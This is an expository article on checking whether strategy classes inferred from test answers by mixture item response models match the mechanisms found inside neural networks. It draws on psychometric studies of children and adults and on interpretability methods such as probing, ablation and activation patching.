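# Checking strategy classes inferred from test responses against the mechanisms inside AI models

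## What a strategy class is, and what can be seen inside a neural network

Item response theory is the part of psychometrics, the science of mental testing, that explains each answer on a test by the person's ability and the item's difficulty. A mixture item response model extends it to populations that contain several unobserved groups, each with its own item difficulties. Psychologists often interpret these groups as people who solve the items in different ways, but they could seldom check this interpretation because a test records only the answers. Neural networks now take tests too, and a researcher with access to a trained network can record the computation behind an answer, alter it, and observe what happens to the answer. Researchers can therefore compare the groups inferred from networks' answers with how the networks in each group solve the items.

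The idea of such groups comes from cases where test takers get the same score by solving different items. For example, Anna and Ben both score two on a four-item test, but Anna gets only items 1 and 2 right, and Ben gets only items 3 and 4 right.

### One set of difficulties, or several

The Rasch model, the simplest model in item response theory, gives the chance of a correct answer to item i as

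P(correct) = exp(θ − bᵢ) / (1 + exp(θ − bᵢ)),

where θ is the person's ability and bᵢ the difficulty of the item. A person whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and a person one unit above it about 73% of the time. Each item has the same difficulty for everybody. It follows that the total score contains all the information about ability: two people with the same total on the same items get the same estimate, whichever items they solved. Anna and Ben come out equal, and under the model the difference between their answers is chance. With two people it may well be. With a thousand people, half of them answering like Anna and half like Ben, nobody would believe it.

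The mixture Rasch model drops the assumption that an item is equally hard for everybody. Each person belongs to one of several classes, and item i has difficulty bᵢₖ in class k. Jeon (2018), in *A Constrained Confirmatory Mixture IRT Model*, sets it out in two steps. Within a class the Rasch formula holds, with bᵢₖ in place of bᵢ. The population then mixes the classes in proportions πₖ, which sum to one. For a whole pattern of answers x this gives

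P(x) = Σₖ πₖ ∫ ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | θ, bᵢₖ) fₖ(θ) dθ,

where fₖ is the distribution of ability in class k. The product is the chance of the pattern for a person of known class and known ability. The integral averages that chance over the abilities found in the class, and the sum averages over the classes. People in the same class can therefore still be better or worse at the test. A class of this kind is a response class: a group of test takers that a statistician infers from their answers and from nothing else.

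Two 1990 papers proposed models of this type, with rather different aims. Rost (1990), in *Rasch Models in Latent Classes*, wanted a test to measure how people solve items as well as how well they solve them. He made no assumption about which items would be hard for whom. An algorithm looks for the division of the sample under which the item difficulties differ most, and the psychologist then interprets the result. Rost's example was a ten-item physics test taken by 869 adults. The plain Rasch model fitted badly. In the two-class model, five items were easier for the larger class (46% of the sample) and the other five were easier for the smaller class (36%). The first five concerned theoretical knowledge, such as that a perpetual motion machine would not work, and the other five concerned practical knowledge, such as how to draw a circuit diagram for two lamps. The remaining 18% had solved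 none or all of the items, and in Rost's model such patterns contain no information about class.

Rost concluded that the population included theoretically oriented and practically oriented people. This conclusion is about what people know, and is little evidence of the steps by which they reach an answer. His two-class model also fit imperfectly. An older kind of model, with four classes and no variation of ability within them, did better on a standard index, and Rost took this as a sign that the Rasch model did not quite hold even within a class.

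*Modeling Item Responses When Different Subjects Employ Different Solution Strategies* (Mislevy and Verhelst, 1990) starts with a theory of the strategies. In this report, a strategy is a procedure for getting from an item to an answer, described step by step. The model requires the psychologist to name the candidate strategies beforehand and to derive from an item's features how hard it is under each. It also assumes that each person uses one strategy for the whole test. For each person, the model is meant to give the probability that they used each strategy and an estimate of their proficiency under it.

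Mislevy and Verhelst's 1987 report version illustrates this with a hypothetical test in which people judge whether two drawings could show the same object. People can rotate the object mentally, which gets harder as the angle grows, or compare its features one by one, which gets harder as the number of features grows. Of the three items, the one with the largest angle has the fewest features, and the one with the smallest angle has the most. They supposed that three quarters of people rotate the object and the rest compare features. If someone misses the item with the smallest angle but solves the other two, the probability that they compared features rises from 0.25 to 0.72.

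Jeon calls the two ways of working exploratory and confirmatory. The exploratory way is more common, and it links classes to strategies only when somebody looks at the finished classes and names them.

### A class probability worked out

A small constructed example shows how answers turn into a class probability. Half of the test takers use strategy A and half use strategy B. Ability is the same for everyone, so that only the strategy makes a difference. The chances of success are these:

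| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Strategy B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

(In Rasch terms, everyone has an ability of about 0.68, and an item has a difficulty of −1.52 under the strategy that suits it and 1.52 under the other.)

Anna's pattern is 1100, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A user of strategy A produces it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.3969, and a user of strategy B with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0009. Because the strategies are equally common, Bayes' rule gives 0.3969 / (0.3969 + 0.0009), or about 0.998, as the probability that Anna belongs to class A. For Ben, the same calculation gives about 0.002. Carla has the same total score of two as Anna and Ben, but she solves items 1 and 3. Her pattern, 1010, has probability 0.0189 under both strategies, so her probability of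 belonging to class A stays at 0.5 and her answers provide no information about which strategy she used.

Like Carla, about 15% of these test takers will have as many successes on items 1 and 2 as on items 3 and 4, and any such pattern gives 0.5. About another 2% will answer so untypically that the calculation favours the wrong strategy. This happens even when the analyst knows the true chances in advance, which no real analyst does.

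The percentage of correct answers per item does not reveal the two groups. Sixty per cent of the test takers solve each of the four items, so the items look equally hard. The groups show up only in which items the same people solve. 45% of people solve both item 1 and item 2, but only 27% solve both item 1 and item 3. If the answers were independent, both figures would be 36%. Rost simulated a larger case of this sort, with 1,800 artificial test takers in two equal groups, where the order of difficulty in one group was the reverse of the order in the other. About half of the test takers solved each item, but his algorithm, starting from random values, still recovered both sets of difficulties.

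It could do so because the items set the groups apart. A separating item is one on which two strategies predict different answers or different chances of success. If both strategies gave a 0.6 chance of success on every item, every response pattern would give a class probability of 0.5, however many people took the test. Mislevy and Verhelst point out that most ordinary tests contain few separating items because they lower the reliability of the total score, so test makers avoid them.

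### The step from class to strategy

The mixture model supports the statistical claim that two sets of item difficulties describe the answers better than one. Psychologists usually want to conclude that the two groups think differently, meaning that they use different procedures, but the statistical claim does not entail this.

The same numbers in the table could arise even if everyone used the same strategy. Suppose all four items are word problems, with farming vocabulary in items 1 and 2 and sailing vocabulary in items 3 and 4. Everyone follows the same procedure of reading the problem, setting up an equation and solving it. Half of the test takers grew up on farms and half by the sea, and people who don't know the words often set up the wrong equation. Anna's class probability is still 0.998, but it is now the probability that she grew up on a farm. The calculation includes success chances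 and class proportions but no term for procedures. More test takers or a better algorithm would not help to decide between the two explanations, though different items might.

A mixture model can describe a population that has no distinct groups. Rijmen and De Boeck's *A Relation between a Between-item Multidimensional IRT Model and the Mixture Rasch Model* considers a test with several kinds of items, each kind drawing on its own ability, in a population where people differ on these abilities only by degree. It proves that this is mathematically the same as a mixture of Rasch models with infinitely many classes. With two abilities, the proof amounts to sorting people by the difference between their two abilities. Among people with the same difference, a single number is enough to place each person, so the Rasch model holds for them. For people with a larger difference, every item of one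 kind is easier by a constant amount and every item of the other kind is harder by a constant amount.

Nobody fits a model with infinitely many classes, but Rijmen and De Boeck also simulated such data, with 20 items and 1,000 people in each data set, and fitted a mixture with only two classes. The fit produced one class on each side of the middle, with the difficulties shifted much as the proof predicts. No one in the simulation belonged to a class, so these were spurious classes, meaning response classes that arise from a wrong model assumption and not from a real group. Haertel (1990) had also given conditions under which a two-class model and a continuous-trait model agree.

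Rijmen and De Boeck therefore warn that if the items fall into sets that shift together from one class to the other, the analyst should strongly suspect several abilities rather than several kinds of people. The constructed example above has this form, with items 1 and 2 shifting one way and items 3 and 4 the other. Rost's physics test, with five items easier for each class, at least resembles it. So two ordinary abilities would produce the same pattern that most naturally suggests two strategies.

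Measures of fit may not settle whether responses reflect two classes or two abilities. Rijmen and De Boeck analysed a questionnaire on which 316 students reported whether they would want to curse, scold or shout in various situations, and whether they would do it. On an index of fit where lower is better, the plain Rasch model scored 8,216, the model with two abilities 8,135 and the model with two classes 8,143. The two extensions improved on the plain model by 81 and 73 points, but differed from each other by only 8.

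The inference also fails in the opposite direction, because a short test may not reveal that test takers answered in two different ways. Mislevy and Verhelst generated answers to four items from 1,000 artificial test takers who followed the Rasch model and 200 who guessed at random. A plain Rasch model, with one set of difficulties and no guessers, fitted all the answers acceptably.

Careful researchers interpret classes using evidence beyond the classes themselves. In *Understanding examinees' item responses through cognitive modeling of response accuracy and response times*, Embretson (2023) applied the mixture Rasch model to 748 young adults who took a 28-item spatial ability test, in which they had to pick the cube that a flat drawing would fold into. She settled on four classes and interpreted them as people who used a spatial strategy, people who used a verbal one, guessers, and people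 who mixed strategies. To support the first two labels, she reported that items requiring more rotation were harder and took longer for the spatial class, while the amount of rotation affected neither accuracy nor time for the verbal class. The verbal class's result would be unexpected if those people were mentally rotating cubes.

This is a good argument, and much better than naming the classes by inspection. It is still an inference made without observing how people solve the items, and Embretson qualifies it with "most likely" and "probably". The fit indices disagreed about the number of classes (one favoured three, another five). She also did not run the comparison with the kind of model that Rijmen and De Boeck describe, because her test would have needed nine categories of items. Going further would require examining the solving itself, which in people means using verbal reports or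 brain imaging, both indirect.

### What a researcher can read and change in a network

Current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of identically designed layers, each with two main parts. One part, attention, moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes how much weight to give every earlier token and adds a weighted mixture of their information to that token's list. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weighting. The other part transforms each token's list separately. After the last layer, the network converts the last token's list into a probability for every possible next token, and those probabilities determine its answer.

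Training sets the network's weights, which then stay the same from one input to the next. The network's internal activity is the set of numbers it computes between receiving a particular input and producing an answer. A researcher who has the weights can save all of this activity for any input and repeat the run as often as needed, with no fatigue or memory of earlier runs to affect the result. The mechanism is the computation inside the network that produces its answer, and the strategy is roughly a description of what that computation does. For example, a network's strategy for addition may include carrying digits, and its mechanism would then include the particular heads that do the carrying.

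Researchers mostly use three techniques to look inside a network, and one invented example can illustrate all three. In the example, a network adds two-digit numbers, and we want to know whether it follows the school method of adding the ones digits, noting any carry, then adding the tens digits and the carry.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a quantity from the network's internal activity. Here the researcher would save the activity at some layer for several thousand sums, label each sum as having a carry or not, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. If the probe does well on the test sums, that layer contains information about the carry. The network may not use this information, since it could be a by-product of something else.

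Ablation means removing or neutralising a component to see whether behaviour depends on it. One way is to replace an attention head's output with its average over many inputs. If the network then gets sums with a carry wrong but still gets sums without one right, it relied on that head for carrying, or for something closely tied to it. If it gets all sums wrong, we learn much less, because the head may only have been reading the digits.

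Activation patching replaces part of a network's internal activity on one input with its activity on another. To test whether a component transmits the carry in addition, a researcher runs the network on 21 + 31, which has no carry, and saves the component's output. The researcher then runs the network on 27 + 35, replacing the component's output with the saved one. Without the patch, the network answers 62. If the component transmits the carry and nothing else, the patched network should answer 52, with the correct ones digit and a tens digit that is one too low. Getting this predicted wrong answer is far better evidence of the component's role than a general breakdown in the network's answers.

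A researcher can repeat such experiments over many components to work towards a circuit, the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given behaviour. For the school method, the circuit might consist of heads that bring the ones digits together, a part that computes the carry, and a part that adds it to the tens. Another network might have memorised all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers, and its circuit would not compute a carry. Because the two networks would give identical answers to every item on a test of two-digit addition, no mixture model could tell them apart on that test, but a patching experiment could.

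### Two ways of grouping the same test takers

Suppose a researcher trains many networks on one task and gives them all the same test items. A mixture item response model can group the networks using only their answers. The researcher can also group them by mechanism, using probing, ablation and patching, and then check whether the two groupings agree.

If the response classes match the mechanisms, the psychologists' way of inferring strategies from response classes will have worked in at least one setting where somebody could check it. If they don't match, the kind of mismatch matters. Networks with different mechanisms might fall into one response class, as the two adding networks would, and we would then suspect that the test lacked items that separate them. Or networks with the same mechanism might fall into several response classes because they differ in how much they practised or on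 what material. That would be more troubling for the study of people, since a psychologist who had only the answers would have reported several strategies where there was one.

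## How strategy classes have been checked in people

Psychologists have long collected records of how people solve test items besides their answers, and their professional standards have called for such records since 1999. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American associations issue jointly, list five sources of evidence for interpreting a test score. One is response-process evidence, meaning evidence that test takers reach their answers in the way the interpretation assumes. Even so, Embretson writes in *Understanding examinees' item responses through cognitive modeling of response accuracy* that studies of response processes are often lacking, especially for large-scale tests.

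Psychologists have had ways to check their strategy classes, but how much those checks could establish is a separate question. The balance scale task is a good place to start, because psychologists have argued about its classes for decades.

### Rules on the balance scale

A child sees a beam with blocks on pegs on each side and predicts whether it will tip left, tip right or stay level. The correct method is to multiply the number of blocks by their distance from the centre on each side, then compare the two products. In the 1970s the psychologist Robert Siegler proposed that children use one of four rules. Under Rule I they consider only the number of blocks. Under Rule II they also consider distance, but only if the two sides have equally many blocks. Under Rule III they always consider both, and guess when the two conflict. Rule IV is the correct method. Other psychologists proposed an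 addition rule, under which the child adds the number of blocks to their distance instead of multiplying the two.

Items that separate such rules are easy to write. *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited* (Hofman, Visser and colleagues, 2015) lists the predicted percentages of correct answers shown below for four types of item. The arrangements of blocks are constructed examples, and "3 at 2" means three blocks on the second peg from the centre.

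| Left side, right side | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Addition | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 at 1, 3 at 2 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 at 2, 1 at 5 | 100 | 100 | 33 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 at 2, 2 at 4 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 at 1, 2 at 3 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 0 | 100 |

Few school tests separate strategies this clearly. Wrong answers also help identify the strategy, since a child using Rule I should miss the top item by predicting that the beam will stay level.

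Siegler assigned each child to the rule that best matched the answers, with an arbitrary limit on mismatches. Jansen and van der Maas (1997), in *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis*, replaced this with a latent class model, which is a mixture model without the ability term, so everyone in a class has the same chance of giving each answer to an item. Among 484 pupils, they found classes that looked like rules, though some were not Siegler's and none was the correct rule. *The development of children's rule use on the balance scale task* (2002), their larger study, covered 905 people aged 5 to 19. Different ages used different rules, some consistently and some not. Shultz and Takane criticized the latent class method and saw advantages in Siegler's scoring. Van der Maas, Quinlan and Jansen replied in *Towards better computational models of the balance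 scale task* that Siegler's scoring is itself close to a very restricted latent class analysis.

One way to test the rules uses only the children's answers. If children follow a rule, all items of one type should be equally hard for them, whatever the exact numbers of blocks and pegs. Hofman and colleagues tested this on the paper-and-pencil answers of 779 children from the 2002 study, analyzing one item type at a time. Assuming equal difficulty gave the best fit in eight of the thirteen classes they found.

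When Hofman and colleagues analysed all the item types together, they needed nine classes. Six matched known rules, and they judged the other three too ambiguous to interpret as rules. Children assigned to the Rule I class had an average probability of 0.95 of belonging to it, but for the other five rule classes the average was between 0.65 and 0.77.

They also analysed 566 children who had played the task as an online game, with a twenty-second limit, immediate feedback and rewards. They found four classes, none of which resembled Rule I, Rule II or Rule IV. These children were younger on average and many had practised a lot, so the game may not explain the difference. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that a rule is a fixed property of a child. Researchers have to check a strategy class under the same conditions as the test that produced it.

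### Written working

Written working records at least some of the steps a person took. To divide 306 by 17, one pupil might write that ten seventeens make 170, subtract, and see that eight more fit into the remaining 136. Another might do long division, digit by digit. If the people in a response class all used the same strategy, their written working should show the same kind of steps.

*Grade-related differences in strategy use in multidigit division in two instructional settings* (Hickendorff, Torbeyns and Verschaffel) reports how 119 Dutch and 122 Flemish pupils in grades four to six solved division problems. Latent class analysis produced three profiles. Children in one profile always worked with whole numbers, like the first pupil above, and children in the other two combined different methods. The researchers formed these profiles from the strategies the children used, so the profiles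 don't test whether classes formed from answers match strategies. To check a mixture item response model with such data, one would have to form classes from the right and wrong answers alone and then compare them with the pupils' written work.

There is also no written record when a pupil works in their head. Hickendorff, Van Putten and colleagues (2010), in *Individual differences in strategy use on division problems*, let 362 sixth graders choose between mental and written working and then required them to write. They found three subgroups with different patterns of choice. Requiring writing produces a record for every pupil, but for those who would have worked mentally, it records a different process from the one of interest. According to *Marije Fagginger Auer* (2016), a summary of her thesis by the graduate school IOPS, Dutch pupils came to use written strategies less and mental ones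 more, so more of their work went unrecorded. The mental strategies were also less accurate, so the pupils who leave a record are not a random sample.

### Asking people what they did

The obvious way to check strategy classes for mental work is to ask people how they solved the problems. If a class is a strategy, its members should describe the same procedure. Researchers can classify these descriptions very consistently. For example, in *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems*, two trained judges agreed on 97% of the problems. But that figure measures whether the judges interpreted the children's descriptions in the same way, and it would be just as high if the children had described procedures they hadn't used.

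Tenison and Anderson (2014), in *Detecting Changes in Math Strategy Use During Learning*, compared students' reports of their strategies with other evidence. They taught twenty students an invented operation in which 11$4 means 11 + 10 + 9 + 8. In a brain scanner, the students solved three such problems repeatedly, mixed with unfamiliar ones. In half of the scans, they chose from a menu after each problem: they had retrieved the answer from memory, calculated it, done part of each, or done something else. Afterwards they solved some of the problems again on paper and explained how.

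The two kinds of report agreed fairly well. For practised problems, students reported retrieval 82% of the time in the scanner and 76% on paper. For unfamiliar problems, they reported calculation 89% of the time in the scanner and 86% on paper. Practice moves people towards retrieval, so one would expect more of it in the later reports, but the small difference was in the opposite direction.

Tenison and Anderson then fitted a mixture model to solving time, a score from the brain images and the reports on paper. The model sorted individual solutions, not people, into hidden states. The best fit had six states, but they concluded that this was too many. The model assumed that time and brain score were independent within a state, but the two correlated at 0.71, and the model had split states to account for the correlation. The extra states were spurious classes, and they arose even though the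 model used much more information than whether answers were right or wrong.

When Tenison and Anderson compared their conclusions with the menu reports, the "partial" strategy did not match. Students chose it for about one problem in ten, but Tenison and Anderson found no such state in the other measures. They did find a difference between early and well-practised retrieval, for which the menu had no option. They had meant to use the menu reports as the ground truth for testing their model, but ended up doubting the reports. They may have been right to, but the times and images may also have been too crude to detect a real mixed strategy. Both measures were imperfect, and there was no further evidence to settle the disagreement.

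Thinking aloud lets people describe their strategy without choosing from a list. In *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving* (Nasvytis and Fan, 2026), 189 adults talked while they corrected false matchstick equations by moving one stick. For one group, all five problems needed the same kind of move, and for the other, each needed a different kind. After their first success, people in the first group solved 84% of the remaining problems, against 44% in the second. The groups differed greatly in what they could reuse, but their speech revealed little of the difference. People in the first group named the type of problem more often, although this was rare, and a classifier trained on what people said about the same problem sorted them into the two groups no better than chance (49%).

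A report can also change what it describes, because a menu may suggest a strategy that the person would not have thought of. Tenison and Anderson found no sign of this when they compared scans with and without questions. It remains a risk with children, who may have no settled way of doing the task. (Inaccurate self-description is not peculiar to people, since a language model can also describe its own addition wrongly.)

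### Response times and eye movements

Response times can test a strategy class without relying on what people know about their own strategies. If members of a class share a strategy, they should be slower on items where it takes more steps. Van der Maas and Jansen, in *What response times tell of children's behavior on the balance scale task* (2003), derived such predictions from Siegler's rules and tested them on 191 people aged 6 to 22. One prediction, which hardly anyone would have made without the rules, was that young adults would be slower than children on certain problems, because multiplying takes more steps than only counting blocks. The young adults were slower on those problems.

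The response times also fitted a different faulty rule, known as a buggy rule, better than the addition rule. Hofman and colleagues later named a class after the addition rule because its answers matched that rule. If the 2003 response-time result is right, some of the children in that class may have been doing something else that leads to the same answers.

Response times are much less informative about a single answer. *Oscillatory electroencephalographic patterns of arithmetic problem solving in fourth graders* reports a median of 1.8 seconds for subtraction problems that children retrieved from memory and 5.2 seconds for those they solved by a procedure. But the slowest retrieval took over 10 seconds and the fastest procedure took under 1.3. Practice increases this overlap by speeding up calculation until a fast calculation takes as long as a slow retrieval.

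Response times are a separate test of strategy classes only if they were not used to form them. Embretson formed her four classes from accuracy alone, so the times she examined afterwards met that condition. She also tested the classes against scores from a military aptitude battery. The class she took to be solving spatial items verbally was the only one whose spatial scores correlated significantly with verbal ability. But that class's spatial scores also correlated with mathematical reasoning and technical aptitude, so general ability might explain the pattern about as well as a verbal strategy.

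*How Does Incorporating the Response Times into Mixture Modelling Influence the Identification* (Yıldırım Hoş and Uysal Saraç, 2025) analysed data from 1,180 Turkish students in PISA 2022, an international school assessment. In the best-fitting of its four models, response time helps decide which class a student belongs to, instead of being held back to check the classes afterwards. This may well sort the students better, but one class answering faster cannot also confirm the classes, because response time helped to form them.

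Eye tracking records where a person looks, in what order and for how long. On the balance scale it would be a fair test of Rule I, since a child who ignores distance has no reason to count pegs. It would separate the addition rule from the correct one poorly, because both need the same four numbers. A child may also look at something without using it. Van der Maas and Jansen had to restate Rule II to say that children always take in the distance but do not always apply it correctly. Such a child might look at the pegs on every item, whether or not the distance affected the answer. A probe on a neural network has the same weakness, since it can find information that the network does not use.

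### Brain imaging and brain stimulation

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. If two classes use different strategies, their members should show different activity on the same items. Tenison and Anderson trained a classifier to distinguish practised problems from unfamiliar ones, testing it each time on a student left out of the training. It labelled 60% of the practised problems and 11% of the unfamiliar ones as practised, which is far better than chance. However, the classifier used blocks of brain over a centimetre across, with one value per block for each problem. This may be enough detail to distinguish remembering from calculating, but not to detect a carried digit. Also, activity that accompanies a strategy need not be part of it.

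Education researchers can intervene by changing which strategy children use. In *Solution strategies and adaptivity in complex division*, a chapter Fagginger Auer co-wrote, 86 Dutch twelve-year-olds solved division problems first as they liked, then only mentally, then only in writing. This let the researchers measure each child's accuracy and speed under both strategies, which a mixture model can only estimate for whole classes. *Training Can Increase Students' Choices for Written Solution Strategies and Performance* (Fagginger Auer, Hickendorff and van Putten, 2018) describes training 147 sixth graders who were below average in mathematics. Such studies show what happens when a child switches strategy, but they don't identify the steps the child was taking before.

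Magnetic stimulation of the brain is the closest equivalent in people to ablation. Fresnoza, Christova and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociating Arithmetic Operations in the Parietal Cortex*, applied one pulse per second for fifteen minutes, which should temporarily dampen the tissue underneath. They predicted that dampening the left angular gyrus, which many studies link to remembered arithmetic facts, would slow retrieved answers. They expected calculated answers to slow when they dampened part of the left intraparietal sulcus, which studies link to handling quantities. Sixteen volunteers solved 72 subtractions and multiplications before, during and after stimulation of each site and of a control site at the top of the head. After each session, they marked every problem as retrieved or calculated.

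Stimulating the angular gyrus slowed retrieval, as predicted, but it also slowed the calculation of multiplications. Stimulating the sulcus slowed nothing. The evidence for any selective effect is weaker than these results suggest, because such an effect would be a change over time that depends on both site and strategy, and that interaction was not significant (p = 0.09). The strategy labels were also rough, since a single tick covered five attempts at the same problem.

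Error rates began at about 4% and fell. The volunteers became slower or faster but kept giving the same answers, so there were no wrong answers to compare with a prediction.

Brain injuries and surgery do produce errors, but the pattern is no clearer. Fresnoza and colleagues cite patients with damage to the intraparietal sulcus who could no longer subtract but still knew memorised facts, which fits the theory. They also cite a patient who could still multiply despite damage to the left angular gyrus, and four patients in whom electrical stimulation during surgery disrupted both operations at both sites.

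None of these methods can change one step of a person's reasoning without changing the rest. Suppose a girl sees a balance beam with three blocks at distance 2 on the left and two blocks at distance 4 on the right, and correctly says that the right side will go down. She may have added blocks and distance on each side and compared 5 with 6, or multiplied them and compared 6 with 8. If a psychologist could replace her result for the left side with her result from another item, where she saw five blocks at distance 1, her answer would show which rule she used. If she adds, she now has 6 on both sides and should say that the beam stays level. If she multiplies, she has 5 against 8 and should still say right. A few more replacements would show whether she applies the rule consistently.

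## Choosing the networks and the test items

Researchers can make such replacements in a neural network, but the replacements are a fair check on the response classes only if suitable networks took the test and its items could distinguish the networks' strategies. Researchers have to choose both the networks and the items before looking inside any network.

### What counts as a test taker

In a study of people, each row of the data represents one person. In a study of networks, a row could represent a separately trained network, a checkpoint (a copy of a network saved partway through training), a published language model, or one of many attempts by the same model.

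| Test taker | Number available | Independence | Access to internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks from different seeds | Tens of language models, hundreds of small networks | High, for one design and one kind of training data | Full |
| Checkpoints of one run | Often over a hundred | Low | Full |
| Published language models | Thousands | Mixed, since many share a parent | Full if the weights are public, otherwise little |
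| Repeated attempts by one model | Unlimited | None as test takers | Same as for the model |

Networks that differ only in their seed, the random starting point of a training run, come closest to a sample of people. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides fifty language models, ten seeds at each of five sizes. On two sets of multiple-choice science questions, networks of the same size agreed at about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Their answers therefore vary, as a mixture model requires, although some of the variation may come from guessing because the networks are small.

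Fifty networks is a small sample for such a model. If a response class has ten members, the standard error of an item's difficulty in that class is at least 0.63 on the Rasch scale, nearly half the gap between items its members solve 90% and 70% of the time. The practical choice is usually to train several hundred small networks on a single task.

Fine-tuning one parent many times, which means training copies of a finished network further on a new task, takes less computation than training many networks from scratch. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), all 100 started from the same pretrained network, yet some came to use syntax while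 others mostly matched words. Networks with the same parent can therefore learn different strategies, though they are still more alike than networks with different parents. In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), pairs with the same parent gave the same answer to 92.2% of the items on HANS, a test built to expose word matching, compared with 88.1% for pairs with different parents. The 100 networks are a fair sample of what fine-tuning can produce from one parent, but they provide little evidence about other parents.

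Checkpoints from one training run are much more closely related. Van der Wal and colleagues saved 154 per run, and late in training the checkpoints' answers increasingly match the final network's. Treating them all as test takers would count nearly the same network many times. They are more useful for finding when a network changes its strategy.

Leaderboards, which rank published models by their test scores, offer far more models. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used answers from more than 3,000 models, and *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) analysed 6,544 entries. Takayama and Shimizu caution that 6,544 is not the number of independently developed model families. Li and colleagues' data included 321 models from a single family, Mixtral.

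A model that samples its answers can also take the same test a thousand times. Because its weights stay the same, repeating the test measures one test taker better but doesn't add more test takers. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that a model got right or wrong together across attempts. None of the twelve sets of independent attempts showed such groups. The groups appeared when all the questions in an attempt shared a random seed for sampling or the same worked examples in the prompt. A mixture model fitted to those attempts could easily have sorted them into classes.

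### How related models create classes

A mixture item response model treats test takers as independent after accounting for their class, their ability and the items. Networks that are near-copies of each other break this assumption because they share quirks, and the model counts each copy as independent evidence.

Suppose fifty unrelated networks answer 20 items, and adding a second class raises the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that the statistical model gives to the data) by 10. The second class adds 21 parameters, 20 difficulties and a class proportion. Under the BIC, a common index of fit, the two-class model is better only if the gain exceeds half the number of added parameters times the logarithm of the sample size. Here that threshold is 10.5 × ln 50, or about 41, so the one-class model has the better BIC. Now suppose a leaderboard lists ten identical copies of each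 network. The gain rises to 100, but the threshold rises only to 10.5 × ln 500, or about 65. The two-class model now has the better BIC, although the copies have added no information.

Real networks that are related are not identical, so the effect will be weaker. It can also occur in studies of people. *Exposure patterns among Coast Guard responders to the Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* warns that fit statistics could overestimate the number of classes because some responders served at the same places and times.

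In a small real case, Ali analyzed 24 language models' answers to 500 questions and found a weak pattern that a single skill did not explain (p = 0.026 and 0.041 under two versions of the single-skill model). Before running this test, Ali had listed groups of siblings, such as successive releases of the same model. Keeping only one model from each group removed five models and made the pattern insignificant, whichever one Ali kept. Removing five other models at random never had this effect in 24 tries. The pattern was borderline from the start, but it seems to have depended on the siblings.

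A class that consists of one model family may still correspond to a real mechanism that the descendants inherited. In one school subject, Takayama and Shimizu found a separate band of models with an unusual relation between estimated ability and average score. Most models in the band descended from Mistral models. If every member of such a band used the same mechanism, that would count as only one agreement between class and mechanism, not several hundred, because training may have produced the mechanism only once.

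Models can be related even when their names don't show it. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions both missed.

Language models also share many errors. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Having the same developer raised that rate by only about two percentage points. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which studied rough numerical estimates, found that models of the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of models from three developers correlated at 0.77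 on average, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. A thousand published models therefore probably vary less than a thousand people.

Errors that nearly all models make need not produce spurious classes, because the item difficulties can absorb them. The risk comes from pairs or families of models that agree more than their abilities and the items would predict. A researcher can look for them by fitting a one-class model and correlating its residuals for each pair of test takers. When Ali did this, two of the sibling pairs had the highest correlations among the 276 pairs.

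### Why only separating items count

Three made-up strategies for adding three-digit numbers illustrate what a test item can reveal. *Full carry* is the method taught in school. *One-step carry* adds 1 to a column only if the original digits in the column to its right sum to ten or more, so it misses carries caused by other carries. *No carry* ignores all carries.

| Item | Full carry | One-step carry | No carry |
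|---|---|---|---|
| 321 + 245 | 566 | 566 | 566 |
| 327 + 235 | 562 | 562 | 552 |
| 357 + 245 | 602 | 502 | 592 |

The top item does not distinguish between the strategies. Full carry and one-step carry give different answers on only about 9% of all three-digit sums, so a network that uses one-step carry would score about 91% on a random test and would look like one that uses the school method but makes occasional mistakes.

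Suppose strategy A solves an item with probability p and strategy B with probability q. By Bayes' rule, a right answer multiplies the odds of A against B by p/q, and a wrong one multiplies them by (1 − p)/(1 − q). Anna's two right and two wrong answers gave the factors 3, 3, 7 and 7. Their product, 441, gives the class probability of 0.998. If p equals q, both factors are 1 and the item leaves the odds unchanged.

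The average evidence from an item, when the test taker uses strategy A, is the expected logarithm of this factor:

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measured in nats. Moving from even odds to odds of 100 to 1 takes ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. With success chances of 0.9 for users of A and 0.3 for users of B, an item yields 0.79 nats on average, so six items are enough. With 0.9 and 0.7, an item yields about 0.116 nats, so the test needs about 40 items. With 0.99 and 0.97, an item yields about 0.009 nats, so the test needs about 500. Users of B make three times as many errors as users of A in both of the last two cases, but errors are ten times rarer in the final one.

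These numbers are averages. After 40 items with chances of 0.9 and 0.7, about 63% of A's users would have odds of at least 100 to 1 in favour of A, and about 4% would have odds favouring B.
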